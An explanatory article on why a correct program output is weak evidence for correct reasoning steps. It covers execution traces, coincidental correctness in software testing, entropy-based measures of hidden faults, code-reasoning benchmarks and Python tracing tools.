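# Checking reasoning steps against execution traces, and why correct program output is not enough

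## What an execution trace records, and which reasoning it can check

An execution trace records one run of a computer program, listing in order each instruction that ran and the values the program held at that point. Programmers have long used traces to find faults, and teachers have beginners fill them in by hand as tables. More recently, researchers have used them to check the reasoning of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models often write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning is about a program, anyone can run the program and compare the reasoning with the trace.

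Comparing reasoning steps with an execution trace is worthwhile because a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps are correct. A program can execute a faulty instruction and still give the correct result, which testers call coincidental correctness. Similarly, a model can predict a program's result correctly while misdescribing how the program reached it.

### One run, step by step

A program consists of instructions, called statements, and stores its working values under names, called variables. The *program state* at one point of a run is the set of variables in use there, with the value and type of each. (Type matters because a computer can halve the number 2 but not the written character "2".) Many statements change the state. Others test it, and the result determines which statement runs next. This choice is a *control-flow decision*, and it occurs at branches, where the program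 does one thing or another, and at loops, where it repeats or stops.

A small function named find_peak, which Thakur, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Think Like You Execute*, use as their opening illustration, contains all of this. It takes a list of numbers and looks for a peak, meaning a number larger than its neighbours. In plain English its lines are:

1. Set left to 0 and right to the last position in the list.
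2. Test whether left is smaller than right. If so, go on to line 3; if not, jump to line 7.
3. Set mid to the position halfway between left and right, rounding down.
4. Test whether the number at mid is smaller than the number just after it. If so, do line 5; if not, do line 6.
5. Set left to mid + 1 and go back to line 2.
6. Set right to mid and go back to line 2.
7. Return left.

The idea is to halve the search each time round. If the numbers are still rising at the midpoint, there is a peak somewhere further right; if they are falling, there is one at the midpoint or to its left. Positions count from 0, so in the list [1, 3, 5, 4, 2] the number 5 stands at position 2. Programmers write this as arr[2] = 5, where arr is the list. Here is the whole run on that list, with the state after each step:

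| Step | Line that ran | left | right | mid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | – |
| 2 | 2 (0 < 4, yes) | 0 | 4 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 (5 < 4, no) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 (0 < 2, yes) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 (3 < 5, yes) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 (2 < 2, no) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 7 (returns 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The list itself also belongs to the state, but it never changes here, so the table leaves it out.

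A trace is a sequence of pairs (l₁, σ₁), (l₂, σ₂), …, (l_T, σ_T), where l_t is the statement that ran at step t, σ_t is the state just after it, and T is the number of steps, 11 in this case. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) uses an older convention that pairs each statement with the state just *before* it. Under that convention, step 5 would still show right = 4. Both conventions carry the same information for everything up to the last statement, but anyone comparing a claim with a trace has to know which one the trace uses, or a true claim about line 6 will look false.

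The remarks in brackets are for the reader and are not part of the pairs. Without them, the trace shows the decision at step 4 only by the fact that line 6 then ran and line 5 did not. *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines traces by the same kind of pairs and therefore draws two types of question from them. Control-flow questions ask which statement runs next, and data-flow questions ask for a variable's new value or type.

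### Comparing an account with the run

A language model's *chain of thought* is the written steps it produces before its answer. A *step claim* is one checkable statement in a chain of thought, such as "mid is now 2" or "the else branch runs" (the code for when a condition is false).

Thakur and colleagues print a model's account of find_peak next to the run above. The account matches step 1, where left is 0 and right is 4, and step 3, where mid is 2. It then wrongly has the function compare arr[2] with arr[1]. At step 4, the program compared arr[2], which is 5, with arr[3], which is 4.

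The error is easy to miss because arr[2] is larger than arr[1], and the program does compare them, but not until step 8. Someone who only searched the trace for the comparison would find it and accept the claim. A claim about a step therefore has to match the trace at that step.

The account's next claim, that the peak lies to the right, follows from the wrong comparison. It implies that line 5 ran and set `left` to 3, but in the actual run, line 6 ran and set `right` to 2. If the program had set `left` to 3 at this point, it would have returned position 3, where the number is 4, next to the larger number 5. The final claim, that the function adjusts until it converges, is too vague to check, and the account doesn't include a return value.

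Suppose the model had added "and so the function returns 2". A *final-output check*, which compares only the end result with the expected result, would have passed the account despite both errors. A *step check*, which compares a step claim with the execution trace, catches the first error at step 4 and the second at step 5.

Some sentences in a chain of thought do not reduce to step claims. Thakur and colleagues also print a corrected account, which a model wrote from the trace and their software then checked against it. Its values and branches are all correct, but it also says that the comparison at position 2 shows the search to be past the peak, when position 2 *is* the peak. Comparing values and branches cannot catch this error, because no entry in a trace corresponds to "past the peak". The error is harmless here, but explanations of programs contain many such glosses.

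### Three things people want to check

A trace is ground truth for what one program did on one input, meaning that a grader can treat it as correct. How much the grader can settle with a trace depends on what is being checked.

Checking a program's logic against a trace requires a specification, a statement of what the program ought to do, which the trace itself does not contain. For example, on the list [9, 1, 2, 3, 1], find_peak looks at the middle, sees the numbers rising from 2 to 3, moves right and returns position 3. That is correct if the function should find any number larger than its neighbours, but wrong if it should find the largest number in the list, which is the 9 at position 0. The trace is identical in both cases. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict values in the middle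 of a run, and notes that software correctness still requires a specification and independent verification. Once there is a specification, a trace is very useful for finding the step at which a run went wrong.

A model's account of a given program's run is the case that traces fit best. The question there is what the program did, and the trace is a record of exactly that. Whether the program is any good does not matter. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) makes this explicit in the prompt it uses to have a language model turn traces into prose. The prompt warns that the code may have bugs and may not do what its names suggest, and it tells the model to follow the trace anyway and to propose no repairs. An account that "corrects" a faulty program in passing is a wrong account. (Whether the written steps are also the ones that produced the model's answer, its *faithfulness*,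 is a separate question, and a trace of the program contains no record of the model's own computation.)

The trace fits the reasoning most loosely when the reasoning is a solution to a word problem that a program mirrors. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, produce training material of this kind from programming-contest problems and programs that the contest judge accepted. A language model removes the contest wording and puts the mathematical core into an everyday story. The researchers then add probes to the program that report intermediate values, run it, and have the model write a worked solution around those values. The trace can serve as ground truth for the numbers in the solution only if the story and the program represent the same problem. Running the program does not test whether they do, since a language model wrote the story. The judge's acceptance also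 does not prove the program sound, because the judge's tests check only final output.

The same gap appears when a model translates in the other direction, from a problem into code. In *PAL* (2022), short for program-aided language models, the model turns a word problem into a program, and an interpreter runs it to calculate the answer. The paper describes the answer as guaranteed to be accurate if the model wrote the right program steps. But the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter also executes a wrong program faithfully, so it doesn't catch mistakes in translating the problem. For example, a word problem might ask which of five cairns on a ridge is highest, with heights 9, 1, 2, 3 and 1, and the model might call find_peak. Every step would run correctly, but the answer would be the wrong cairn.

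A step that contradicts the trace is an error in an account of a run, but in a solution to a word problem it may just belong to another method. Given heights 1, 3, 5, 4 and 2, for example, a person can read along the row and pick out the 5 without computing a midpoint. That solution is sound, even though it shares almost nothing with the trace of find_peak except the answer.

### From written-out states to output-only tests

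*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) began the practice of having language models write out program states. Models at the time were poor at predicting what a program would return, and Nye and colleagues suspected this was partly because the models had to produce the result in one go. To improve the answers, they trained a model to write in a "scratchpad" before answering. There it wrote each line that ran, alternating with the values of the local variables, a record they called the program's trace. On small artificial programs, a model with about 137 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) predicted 20% of results correctly when trained to answer directly and 41.5% when trained to write the trace first.

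Nye and colleagues had the model write out its traces, so they could grade them separately from the outputs. They used human-written programs, restricted to 212 tasks whose traces were short enough for the model to write out. After training on a few hundred problems, the model gave the right output in 24.6% of the test examples but a fully correct trace in only 6.7%. So about three in four of its right outputs followed a trace with at least one mistake. This standard is strict, since a single wrong value makes the whole trace count as incorrect. With far more training data, the figures rose to 46.0% for outputs and 41.9% for traces, which closed most of the gap.

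Later benchmarks often dropped the steps. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and the output it yields. In output prediction, the model is given the function and the input and must state the output. In input prediction, it is given the function and the output and must find any input that produces that output. Grading consists of running the function on the input and checking whether it returns the output. This takes little compute and leaves little room for dispute, and Gu and colleagues kept it that way by excluding functions that behave randomly or have *side effects*, which are changes beyond the return value.

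They did let some models reason in writing first. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, went from 63% to 81% on output prediction with a chain of thought. Tang and colleagues have since passed 81% with a model of only 7 billion parameters. But the benchmark graded none of the written steps. Input prediction also has no single trace to grade them against, since many inputs can lead to the same output. For example, find_peak returns 2 for both [0, 1, 2] and [1, 3, 5, 4, 2].

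One sample function in CRUXEval removes all trailing a's from a text, then all trailing e's. Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the text ends in e, so the first statement removes nothing and the second removes the two e's. GPT-4 predicted "xxxx", which would be the output if the two statements ran in the opposite order. Other misreadings also lead to that answer, and the benchmark records only that it is wrong. Asking for the text after the first statement, which should still be "xxxxaaee", would help distinguish these misreadings.

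## Why a correct output does not confirm the steps behind it

GPT-4's answer "xxxx" was visibly wrong, so anyone who graded it knew to look for a mistake. But a mistake can also leave the output correct. Software testers call this *coincidental correctness*, a term that goes back to Timothy Budd's 1980 PhD thesis. They worked out how it happens long before language models existed, and most of what they found also applies to written reasoning.

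### What has to happen before a fault shows

For a faulty statement to produce a wrong output, three things must happen in the same run:

1. The run reaches the statement.
2. The statement corrupts the program state, so that some variable holds a wrong value.
3. The corruption reaches the output.

*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) sorts tests by whether the run reaches the fault, whether the program state becomes wrong, and whether the output becomes wrong. A test fails if all three happen. In *weak* coincidental correctness, the run reaches the fault but the state stays correct. In *strong* coincidental correctness, the state becomes wrong but the output is still correct. Many papers use "coincidental correctness" only for strong cases, and some call those "failed error propagation", so percentages from different papers are not always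 comparable.

Their example of a weak case is a function that should return the median (the middle value) of three numbers x, y and z. It first sets m to z. If y is smaller than z and x is smaller than y, it correctly sets m to y. If y is smaller than z and x is between them, it should set m to x, but it sets m to y. The rest of the function is correct, and it ends by returning m.

On the input (3, 3, 5), the faulty line runs and copies y into m. It should copy x, but both are 3, so the state and the output are still correct. On (2, 1, 3), the same lines run in the same order, but the faulty line sets m to 1 instead of 2, and the function returns 1. The fault is harmless only when x and y are equal. This function cannot produce a strong case, because m doesn't change between the faulty line and the return, so a wrong m always makes the output wrong.

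Even one test that runs a faulty line and still passes can mislead a debugging tool. The Tarantula score rates how suspicious a line is by comparing how often failing and passing tests run it. In a suite of six tests where only (2, 1, 3) fails, the faulty line scores 0.833 because (3, 3, 5) also runs it but passes. Without (3, 3, 5), the line scores 1, the maximum.

Strong cases need a later statement that hides the damage. Clark and Hierons, in *Squeeziness* (2011), give an example in which a program should add 2 to x and then, if the result is positive, replace it with its remainder after division by 4. The faulty version multiplies x by 3 instead of adding 2. For the first few inputs, this happens:

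| Input | x after the first line (faulty / intended) | Output (faulty / intended) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | weak coincidence |
| 2 | 6 / 4 | 2 / 0 | test fails |
| 3 | 9 / 5 | 1 / 1 | strong coincidence |
| 4 | 12 / 6 | 0 / 2 | test fails |
| 5 | 15 / 7 | 3 / 3 | strong coincidence |

For an input n, the two values after the first line differ by 2n − 2, which is a multiple of 4 exactly when n is odd. The program therefore passes on every odd positive input and fails on every even one. A tester who tried 1, 3, 5 and 7 would see four correct outputs, even though the program's first line is wrong.

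### How later steps hide a wrong value

The remainder operation hides the error because it gives the same result for many values of x. Both 5 and 9 give 1, so the program's state no longer shows which value x had. A wrong state can go undetected only if the rest of the program turns it and the correct state into the same output. Clark and Hierons call this a collision.

The *domain-to-range ratio* is the number of possible inputs to a piece of code divided by the number of possible outputs. It is a crude measure of the potential for collisions. Adding 2 has a ratio of 1, since different inputs always give different results. For whole numbers from 1 to 20, taking the remainder after division by 4 has a ratio of 20/4 = 5, and testing whether the number exceeds 10 has a ratio of 20/2 = 10.

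The ratio of inputs to outputs does not reflect how evenly the inputs are spread over the outputs. Suppose a piece of code receives one of six equally likely states and outputs A or B, a ratio of 3. If three states lead to each output, two different states picked at random have a 0.4 probability of producing the same output. If one state leads to A and five lead to B, that probability rises to 0.67, although the ratio is still 3.

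Entropy captures this difference. The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x. For n equally likely values it comes to log₂ n. Clark and Hierons measure what a piece of code destroys as H(I) − H(O), the entropy of its input minus the entropy of its output. If the output depends only on the input, this equals the *conditional entropy* H(I | O), the uncertainty about the input that remains for someone who knows the output. In the even split above, the output always leaves three candidates, so the loss is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. In the uneven split, it leaves five candidates five times out of six and a single one otherwise, so the loss is (5/6) × log₂ 5 = 1.935 bits.

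Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*, tested whether such losses predict hidden faults. They ran 7,140,000 tests on 30 programs. Hierons, one of the team, says in his 2017 slides, *Conditional Entropy and Failed Error Propagation in Software Testing*, that 17 of these were toy programs and 13 were functions from statistics packages. The researchers made faulty copies of each program by altering one statement, ran the original and the copies on 5,000 random inputs, and counted how often the state differed just after the altered statement but the output did not. On average, this happened in about one test in ten.

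They then compared the rate of hidden corruption with several entropy measures, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures produce the same ordering and near 0 when the orderings are unrelated. Clark's talk abstract, *An Analysis of the Relationship between Conditional Entropy and Failed Error Propagation*, gives 0.699 for "a statement" and 0.956 for "a program path" (and counts 20 programs, where the published paper has 30). These labels are misleading on their own. According to Hierons's slides, 0.699 is the correlation for a measure that adds the loss in the code before the altered statement to the loss in the code after it. The 0.956 is for the loss in the code after the statement, calculated only over the states that can reach it by one given path, so "a program path" refers to the path leading to the altered statement. The loss along the single path that a run takes after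 that statement had a correlation of only 0.03. One likely reason, which Hierons raises, is that the correct program may take a different path from there.

The high correlations come from experiments in which the researchers knew every state, so they explain why faults stay hidden but don't provide a way to predict this without heavy computation. Patel, Hierons and Clark (2022), in *An information theoretic notion of software testability*, later found a strong correlation for a measure that is simpler to compute, the proportion of entropy a whole program loses between input and output.

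### How common it is

Abou Assi and colleagues summarise an earlier study, led by their co-author Wes Masri, of 148 versions of ten Java programs with artificial faults. Of 19,873 tests, 15.7% were strong cases and 56.4% were weak. The rates varied enormously. In 41 versions there were no strong cases at all, while in one version 3,133 of 3,155 tests were strong cases. (That is more than the 3,120 strong cases behind the 15.7%, so the overall figures are presumably averages over versions and not plain totals.)

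Artificial faults may not resemble real ones, so Abou Assi and colleagues studied 395 real bugs from six Java projects in the Defects4J collection, which includes the fix and tests for each bug. They and their students compared the faulty code with the fix and wrote two small checkers for each bug, one to detect when a run reached the fault and the other to detect when the state became wrong. They counted 930 failing tests, 35,466 strong cases and 56,274 weak ones, or 38.1 strong cases for every failing test. Most of the strong cases come from one project, the Closure compiler, and without it the ratio drops to 7.2. Among the tests that called the faulty function, 30% were strong cases and 47% were weak.

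To find where the wrong values disappeared, they compared states in nine faulty versions of two other programs, which process HTML and XML, at the moment the faulty function returned. In all 464 strong cases the state was still wrong at that moment, so the corruption disappeared later, elsewhere in the program.

They also counted which statements ran between the corruption and the output in Defects4J. The runs that hid the corruption were longer on average than the failing ones and executed more conditionals, remainder operations, multiplications, divisions and calls to other functions. In the mathematics library, the difference was clearest for remainders. Since a longer run contains more of nearly everything, these counts can't show which operation hid the corruption. But a conditional reduces a whole state to yes or no, division often rounds, and multiplying by 0 gives 0 whatever the other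 number is, so the list is what we would expect from the entropy account.

Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, got a very different result from the same collection of bugs. They generated new tests for individual functions and compared everything visible from outside each function with what the fixed version produced. In 258,372 runs, they found no corrupted state that had vanished by the time the function returned. With artificial faults, this happened at a rate of 3.7%. When they ran the whole Closure compiler on JavaScript files, a corruption was hidden in 60 of 528 runs (11.4%), and all 60 came from four bugs.

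Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted as the output. Abou Assi and colleagues record a strong case whenever a test's assertions pass, even if a part of the final state that the test doesn't check is wrong. In many of their 35,466 cases, the error may therefore have been visible in the final state, but the test didn't check for it. Their looser count is still the relevant one for judging reasoning by its answer, because a final-output check also covers only one part of the result.

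### A wrong account with the right answer

Here is an invented account of find_peak on the list [1, 3, 5, 4, 2]:

> The list has five numbers, so left starts at 0 and right at 5. Mid is halfway between them, rounded down, which is 2. The number at position 2 is 5 and the next one is 4, so right becomes 2. Now mid is 1. The number there is 3 and the next one is 5, so left becomes 2. Left and right are equal, so the function returns 2.

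The function does return 2, but `right` starts at 4, the last position, not 5. By coincidence, the error does no harm here, because the midpoint of 0 and 5 is 2.5, which rounds down to 2, the same midpoint the program computes from 0 and 4. The next assignment to `right` overwrites the wrong value, and the account matches the trace from then on. A step check still catches the error at step 1. On the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the same mistake would have produced an account that compares the last number with one that doesn't exist.

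A wrong explanation is harder to catch when its values happen to match the trace. Suppose someone explains that the function sets mid to half of right. The function actually sets mid halfway between left and right, but left is 0 both times this run computes mid, so the wrong rule gives 2 and then 1, exactly as in the trace. The error therefore can't be found by comparing values on this input. It can be found on [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], where left has risen to 3 by the second time the program computes mid, and the wrong rule gives 2 where the program computes 3.

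A model may also reach the right output without depending on the steps. For example, it could guess 2 from the name find_peak and a list with one obvious peak. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) saw signs of this in models of that time. They gave the models model-written programs, some subtly wrong, without the problem statements, and asked what each program would return. On inputs where a fault changed the output, every model except GPT-4 frequently predicted what a correct program would have returned. The models did much better on inputs where the faulty program gave the right result. A model that predicts the output from what the code seems meant to do will be right whenever the fault doesn't affect the result.

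### How much a correct output tells

The value of a correct output as evidence depends on how often faulty steps also lead to it. Let p be the probability that the steps are right, judged before anyone sees the output, and let c be the chance that faulty steps give the right output. Assume that right steps *always* give the right output. Correct outputs then come from right steps with probability p and from faulty steps with probability (1 − p)c, so

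P(steps right | output right) = p / (p + (1 − p)c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the steps have a probability p = 0.6 of being right, and that wrong steps still give a correct output with probability c. If c = 0.5, as with a guess at a yes-or-no answer, a correct output raises the probability that the steps are right to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If c = 0.05, as with a guess among twenty equally likely answers, it rises to 0.6/0.62 = 0.97. If c = 1, it stays at 0.6, and the output is no evidence about the steps. These figures assume that right steps always lead to the right output, which makes correct outputs look like slightly better evidence than they are. If right steps led to the right output only 90% of the time, perhaps because of slips in copying out the answer, the 0.75 would fall to 0.73.

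In practice c is rarely known, and faulty steps do not end in random answers. Nye and colleagues report that the model with little training data produced fully correct traces 6.7% of the time and correct outputs 24.6% of the time. If every correct trace ended in a correct output, c was roughly 0.19. That is fairly low, yet a correct output raised the probability of a fully correct trace only from 0.07 to 0.27, because so few traces were correct.

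### Testing harder

One output from one input is a poor test. Testers can improve on it by testing smaller units, putting assertions inside the code (statements that stop the run if a value is wrong), or trying more inputs.

Jahangirova and colleagues' results support the first of these. Corrupted states that vanish somewhere in a large program may be visible when a single function returns. In their tests of single functions with real faults, assertions inside the code would have caught nothing that a thorough check of the visible results missed, but for runs of a whole system they recommend checking intermediate results. Hierons notes that an assertion after every statement would eliminate hidden corruption but is not practical. Checking every statement is more practical for an account of a given program, because the trace already holds the value after each statement and nobody has to work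 out what it should be.

Neither smaller units nor assertions help with weak coincidences, because the fault has no effect on the state and only a different input can expose it. An assertion after the first line of the tripling program detects the fault on inputs 3 and 5, but on input 1 the fault produces no wrong value. Such runs are common. Jahangirova and colleagues found that the fault had no effect on the state in 119,362 of 258,372 runs of single functions (46%).

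Testing more inputs helps quickly if faulty steps produce correct outputs independently on each input. If they pass one test with probability c, they pass n tests with probability cⁿ. With c = 0.5 and a prior probability p = 0.6 that the steps are right, five correct outputs raise that probability to 0.98.

But a faulty solution that passes one test by coincidence is often more likely to pass others. Suppose half of all faulty solutions pass every test in a suite and the other half pass none. For any one test, c is still 0.5. After the first correct output, however, the only faulty solutions left are those that pass every test, so the probability stays at 0.75 however many more tests the solution passes. The tripling program behaves this way if a tester tries only odd numbers. In the version where 3,133 of 3,155 tests were strong cases, someone who drew 100 tests at random would have had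 a roughly even chance of drawing only strong cases.

A new test is useful only if a program that passed the earlier tests could fail it. *Software Entropy* (2026) defines entropy as the uncertainty about which program one has, given the tests it passes. A test that every remaining candidate passes does not change that uncertainty.

### AI-written code that passes its tests

Such shared blind spots have turned up on a large scale in AI-written code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system submits a patch, a change to the project's code, and the benchmark counts the problem as solved if the patch passes tests the system has not seen. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) described a flaw in how the parent benchmark, SWE-bench, validates patches, which weakened its tests.

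In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the 500 problems and ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 contained wrong logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

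In one of the problems, a program must send a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. The correct patch first converts the password to text. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. This is a weak coincidence, like (3, 3, 5) in the median function, because the faulty line runs and stores the same value as the correct line would. A password given as a number exposes the fault, but more text passwords would not, even if the test also compared the stored values in a trace.

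Yu and colleagues also separated the effect of reaching more code from that of choosing more revealing inputs. Their first batch of new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 problems. Adding tests that ran previously unexecuted lines near the patch raised this number only to 198, while adding tests designed to defeat deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. Of the three conditions, reaching the fault was seldom the one the tests failed to meet.

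*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap with a newer model. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 85.0% of the same 500 problems. For each passing patch, an AI auditor searched for an input on which the patch behaved differently from the developers' own fix. Patches for 58.2% of the problems passed both the tests and this search. The paper gives the loss as 26.8% of passing patches, but that is the difference in percentage points. The loss is 31.5% of passing patches.

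Some of those patches may still be acceptable, since a problem description can allow more than one behaviour. Yu and colleagues found that their own tests for 53 of the 500 problems at first required details specific to the developers' fix, and they corrected the tests before reporting the 19.78%. Their estimate is probably the safer one for the systems it covers, though it would also miss any error that the new tests don't trigger.

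Additional tests can miss certain kinds of bugs when language models write them. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that tests built mainly from model-generated data missed bugs in human-written programs far more often than bugs in model-written ones. It also identifies test case diversity as one of the main factors in how many errors a suite detects.

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) examined AI-written code for 212 changes to open-source projects. Code from GPT-4o, by then an old model, passed 124 of the 143 test suites available for it. The researchers also compared every change with the human-written version and traced the AI-written code by hand, using inputs that triggered the original bug or represented the intended use. They concluded that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code.

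## How traces are recorded and what they leave out

A running program normally keeps no history. When find_peak sets `right` to 2, the new value overwrites the old one, so anyone who wants a trace has to record the values during the run. Code or tooling that does this without changing the program's result is called *instrumentation*. Thakur and colleagues chose Python partly because its interpreter, the software that runs Python code, has a built-in interface for recording tools, which makes instrumentation convenient.

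### Recording a run line by line

The interface is a function named `sys.settrace`. A tool passes it a trace function, which the interpreter then calls at certain events. The Python documentation's *sys* page lists five kinds of event: the program enters a function, is about to run a line, is about to return, has raised an exception (an error) or, if the tool enables this, is about to run a single interpreter instruction. At each event, the trace function can read the current line number and the running function's local variables. Batchelder's *How C trace functions really work* describes a trace function as the core of coverage.py, a tool that records which lines of a program ran.

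Because a line event comes *before* the line runs, the tracer has to work out what each line did. It saves the variables at one event, compares them with the variables at the next, and logs the differences. The first part of the find_peak run looks like this:

| Event | left | right | mid | Change the tracer logs | Line responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| line 1 about to run | – | – | – | none | – |
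| line 2 about to run | 0 | 4 | – | left = 0, right = 4 | 1 |
| line 3 about to run | 0 | 4 | – | none | 2 |
| line 4 about to run | 0 | 4 | 2 | mid = 2 | 3 |
| line 6 about to run | 0 | 4 | 2 | none | 4 |
| line 2 about to run | 0 | 2 | 2 | right = 2 | 6 |

The raw events therefore follow Weiser's convention, which pairs each statement with the state before it runs. A tool that assigned each change to the event where it was detected would wrongly record line 2 as setting `right` to 2.

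PySnooper and Snoop are debugging tools that record a program's execution automatically. Thakur and colleagues used PySnooper to record function entries, executed lines, variable changes and return values. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) used Snoop to record much the same information for about 15,000 training examples.

The output of such tools is meant for a person at a screen, and much of it is useless for checking claims. Thakur and colleagues removed colour codes, timestamps and file paths, which shortened their traces by about 40% on average. This loses no information about the variables unless the cleaning rules also delete times or paths that the program itself uses.

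### How much detail to record

Recording every line becomes expensive when a program loops. One program in Chen and colleagues' benchmark goes through its input character by character and runs six lines for each. On an input of 1,002 characters, that makes about 6,000 steps. If the recorder saves the whole state each time, the size of the recording is

L = |S₁| + |S₂| + … + |S_T|,

where |S_t| is the size of the state at step t. Chen and colleagues call this sum the cumulative state load and use it to study when models make errors, but it also describes the storage problem. A program that builds a list of 1,000 items one at a time has a recording of about 500,000 items. Logging only the changes doesn't help here if the tool prints the whole list whenever it grows.

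A cheaper method is to insert print statements at chosen points, so that one trace step is one print. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, had a language model insert them after important assignments, directly after loops and just before a function returns, but never inside a loop. They also discarded any example whose trace was still longer than 10 lines. Their training examples had 4.1 prints on average. For find_peak on [1, 3, 5, 4, 2], these rules would produce something like this:

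```
left: 0
right: 4
left: 2
right: 2
return_val: 2
```

This short trace refutes the claim that `right` starts at 5. But it records no midpoints or branches, so a checker can't use it to detect the wrong comparison in the account that Thakur and colleagues present, or the resulting move to the right. The checker should mark such claims as unchecked, since the trace neither confirms nor refutes them. If the only print comes just before the return, the step check tests only the final output. In an enlarged version of Wang and colleagues' training set, 8.3% of the examples had a single print.

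A trace can record part of a loop instead of every pass. Zhang and colleagues allow at most 20 trace lines and forbid printing on every pass of an innermost loop, but they encourage a print when something notable happens, such as a new best value. A reader can then check a claim that the best value rose to 7 against a trace entry, but the trace has no entry for a claim about some other variable on an uneventful pass. Chen and colleagues instead record a single moment. In the 1,002-character program, their inserted code counts the passes, outputs three variables just before pass 502 and ends the run. A second copy of the program does the same right after the loop.

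Inserting prints also requires deciding where they go. When Wang and colleagues had a smaller model place them, it chose the same places as the original model in 84.2% of examples. In the rest, the prints were in a different order or shifted slightly around conditionals, and the researchers consider most of these placements equivalent. But a print before a branch may show different values from one after it, which matters when checking a particular claim. Inserted lines also change the line numbers, so the researchers had to keep a table matching old numbers to new ones for questions about specific lines.

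A tracer can also record steps smaller than a line. Python translates each line into small instructions, and a tracer can be set to receive an event before each one. Line 3 of find_peak, which computes the midpoint, becomes five or six instructions, depending on the Python version: fetch left and right, add them, fetch the number 2, divide, and store the result in mid. The full run then takes several dozen steps instead of 11. The extra steps still don't show the sum of left and right, because it sits in the interpreter's temporary storage, where the trace function can't read it. Chen and colleagues used instruction events to measure how long a run was.

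Since version 3.12, Python has had a second interface, described on the Python documentation's *sys.monitoring* page, that also reports branches directly. These reports help when a whole choice fits on one line, as in `x = a if ready else b`, because the next line is the same whichever value the program picks. Newer versions label the two directions left and right, but according to the same page, either label may go with either branch, so "left" doesn't mean that the condition was true. The second interface can also add much less overhead. A tool can switch events off at individual places in the code, and a debugger with only a few active stopping points adds no overhead.

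Programs in compiled languages such as C++ need a different approach because they run as machine code, with no interpreter to call a trace function. The Clang compiler can add counters that record how often each region of the code runs. One step is then one pass through a region, such as the body of a loop. The counters take up little space, but they don't record the order in which regions ran or any values. Chen and colleagues used the counters to measure the length of a run. To get values from C++ programs, they inserted checkpoints into the source code, as they did for Python. They caution that step counts for C++ and Python are not interchangeable.

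### Checking that the recording did not change the program

Code inserted to record a trace can break the program. Wang and colleagues, for example, let the model split a complicated line into several to make room for a print statement, and a mistake in the split would change the program's logic. The usual safeguard is to compare the program's normal output with and without the inserted code. Zhang and colleagues label every line of trace output, and the output left after removing those lines must be identical to the original program's. Before a model writes any reasoning from the trace, it must compare this remaining output with the known answer, and the researchers discard the example if the two differ. The instructions allow decimal numbers to be off by up to 1%, so a small numerical change could go undetected.

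This safeguard also checks only the final output, so it can miss errors. Inserted code could corrupt a value without changing the output if a later step hides the corruption. Perhaps more often, the program runs correctly but the trace is wrong. A program passes the check even if a trace print comes one line too early, labels `left` as `right`, or is missing altogether, because none of these errors affects the normal output.

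Chen and colleagues ran into this kind of problem. They had confirmed that instrumentation preserved each program's normal output, but after a later audit they still had to correct which checkpoint the questions referred to in seven cases, discard 69 model predictions and collect new ones. In the 1,002-character program, the variable cnt1 is 500 after 501 passes and 2 after 502. If the checkpoint came one pass late, a grader would mark the correct prediction of 500 as wrong, even though the program's normal output would still be 251502. Also recording a short run with a line tracer and comparing the two records would catch many such mistakes.

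Even a tracer that adds no lines to the program can affect it. To log an object, the tracer usually gets its printed form, which a Python programmer can define with custom code. If that code changes a variable, the tracer has altered the run. The trace won't show the lines that made the change, because the interpreter turns tracing off while the trace function runs. Recording also slows a program down, which can matter when several parts of it run at once. Comparing printed output won't detect file changes or network messages.

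### What a trace of variables leaves out

Some of what a program does never appears in a record of its lines and variables, even if the recording is flawless.

**Work inside compiled libraries.** Many functions that Python programs use, including the built-in `sorted`, are written in C. The interpreter runs no Python lines inside them, so a trace records sorting a million prices as a single step and can't be used to check a claim about how the sort proceeded. A related function, `sys.setprofile`, reports when a C function starts and returns, but according to the Python documentation, it passes the tool only the function itself. The newer interface also passes the first argument, but neither passes the result. The result is visible only if the program stores it in a variable.

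Unless a programmer has defined a printed form for a type of object, Python shows only the object's type and memory address, as in `<Account object at 0x7f3a10>`. If the program changes the account's balance from 50 to 80, this text stays the same, so a tracer that compares printed forms logs no change. The tracer could also print the object's contents, including the balance, but some of these may be objects too, and each further level makes the trace longer.

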